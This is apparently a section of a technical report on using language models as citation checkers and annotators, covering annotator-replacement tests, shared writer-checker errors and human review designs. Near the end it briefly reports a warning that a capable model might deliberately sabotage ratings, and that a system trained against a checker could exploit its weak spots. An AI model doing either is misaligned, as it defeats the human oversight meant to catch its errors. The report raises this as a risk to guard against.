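Later studies found little benefit from combining people and models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. People were 49.9% accurate, the model 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was no help in choosing which questions to send to people.

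The potential gain from combining model and human answers was larger in a study by Shi and colleagues. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Claude Sonnet or a person had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, far above either alone. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of help, the tested methods for combining them averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was better, even when the best method was chosen after seeing the results.

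Developers should not use a citation checker's confidence scores to choose which citations people check unless someone has tested those scores on similar material. Developers often send people the citations with borderline scores, but the most damaging errors may be in citations that the checker passes with a high score.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

A developer who wants to stop using human labels entirely needs evidence that the model labels at least as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test needs labels from at least three people, usually on 50 to 100 items.

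The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the rest. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model mark a citation as supported, and Carla marks it as unsupported. When Carla is left out, the model agrees with both Ana and Ben while she agrees with neither, so the item counts for the model. When Ana is left out, she and the model both agree with Ben and disagree with Carla, so the item is a tie and counts for both.

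The model beats a person if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is and ranges from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The most relevant dataset contained news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities. Most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency, meaning whether the article supports the summary. Results improved when the prompt included four rated examples, and two models passed on the ratings as a whole.

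The basic version of this test has a serious weakness for citations, because it can pass a program that never flags a bad one. Suppose 5 of 100 citations are bad and three crowd workers each judge 95% of citations correctly. A program that marks every citation as supported would agree with the workers about as often as they agree with each other, so it would probably pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a citation checker should use.

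*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring agreement beyond chance. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. In the example above, agreement would drop from about 0.45 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the program would fail the test. The test also works when different people labelled different items, as is common with citations.

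Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets, most of them about matters such as sentiment, preference and image content. Models passed in 35.3% of the model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% with the best prompt for each pairing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were usually enough for the test. On the one dataset with independent right answers, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

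As with a benchmark, a developer would have to run the test on citations from their own system, including enough bad ones to measure a catch rate. If people and the model misread a passage in the same way, their shared mistake will count as agreement in any test based on human labels.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checker is more likely to share the writer's errors when both are similar language models. The writer may cite a passage because it has misread "associated with" as "caused by", and a checker that makes the same mistake will pass the citation. Testing the checker on another system's errors would not reveal this problem, even if it caught most of them.

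Shi and colleagues measured how far judges' errors overlap and found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, two models from different companies, and 0.41 between a model and a group of three people. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for a model paired with people. A second model therefore adds some independent information, but people add more. These figures describe two judges of the same task, and a writer's citation errors could overlap more or less with a checker's errors.

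Because models share errors, agreement among several models can't replace a sample checked by people. People also judge less independently if they see a model's answer first, as the table of experiments shows.

### The case for replacement

For most AI answers, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check. Nobody will spend 203 hours checking 10,000 routine citations, but MiniCheck could have checked them for about 20 cents at 2024 prices. People also get tired, skip passages and fill gaps from memory, as the TREC assessors did. When Omar and colleagues replaced a person with a model and the model passed, agreement usually rose. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read the model's explanations were less accurate than the model alone, so adding a human reviewer can reduce accuracy.

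This is a good argument for checking routine citations automatically, warning readers about doubtful ones, and comparing versions of a system during development. It is a weaker argument for doing without human labels because, as Ding and colleagues note, using a prompted judge shifts the work of validation but does not remove it.

### The case for screening with human review

Screening helps reviewers find more errors in the limited time they have. In the first example, they find 270 bad citations in 25 hours of reading, whereas they would find 61 by checking at random for the same time. Screening also keeps a person responsible for each correction, which matters because a rejected citation may be sound, and deleting it would harm the answer.

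The main objection is that nobody sees the 230 bad citations that the checker passes. Reviewers can at least estimate that number by reading a random sample of the passed citations. If they read 300 of the 8,780, they should find about 8 bad ones, which would put the total somewhere between 70 and 390. This takes six more hours, and they can use the errors they find to set a better threshold. Without such a sample, reviewers see the checker's false alarms every day but never its misses, and may come to think it is too strict.

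A second objection is that reviewers make mistakes. If they catch 74% of the bad citations they read, as people with the full article did in the study by Irons and colleagues, they will catch about 200 of the 270. If they see only the checker's explanation, they could miss many more in cases where it wrongly supports the citation. Screening therefore works best when reviewers read the passage and record their own verdict before seeing the checker's reasoning. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it.

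### The case for people on every high-stakes citation

Some errors are too harmful to leave to an automated checker with an unknown catch rate. If a citation supports a drug dose or a legal filing, finding one more bad citation may be worth three hours of a person's reading. Goo and colleagues warn against using their own tool as the only check in safety-critical settings. Jain and colleagues add that even a model more accurate than people on average may have particular weaknesses that a system trained against it could exploit, and that a capable enough model might deliberately sabotage the ratings.

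Even if people read all 10,000 citations, at a 74% catch rate they would miss 130 of the 500 bad ones. Strict screening would leave 141 undetected but require about 50 fewer hours of reading. Specialists may do better than members of the public, but they also have limited time and disagree about borderline support.

For high-stakes citations, a checker is therefore more useful as a second reader than as a filter. People first judge every citation without seeing the checker's verdict. The checker then goes over the citations they accepted, and another person rereads the ones it flags. If AttrScore's errors were independent of the first readers' errors, it would flag 70 of the 130 bad citations they missed, along with nearly 900 sound ones. Rereading these would add about 19 hours to the original 203.
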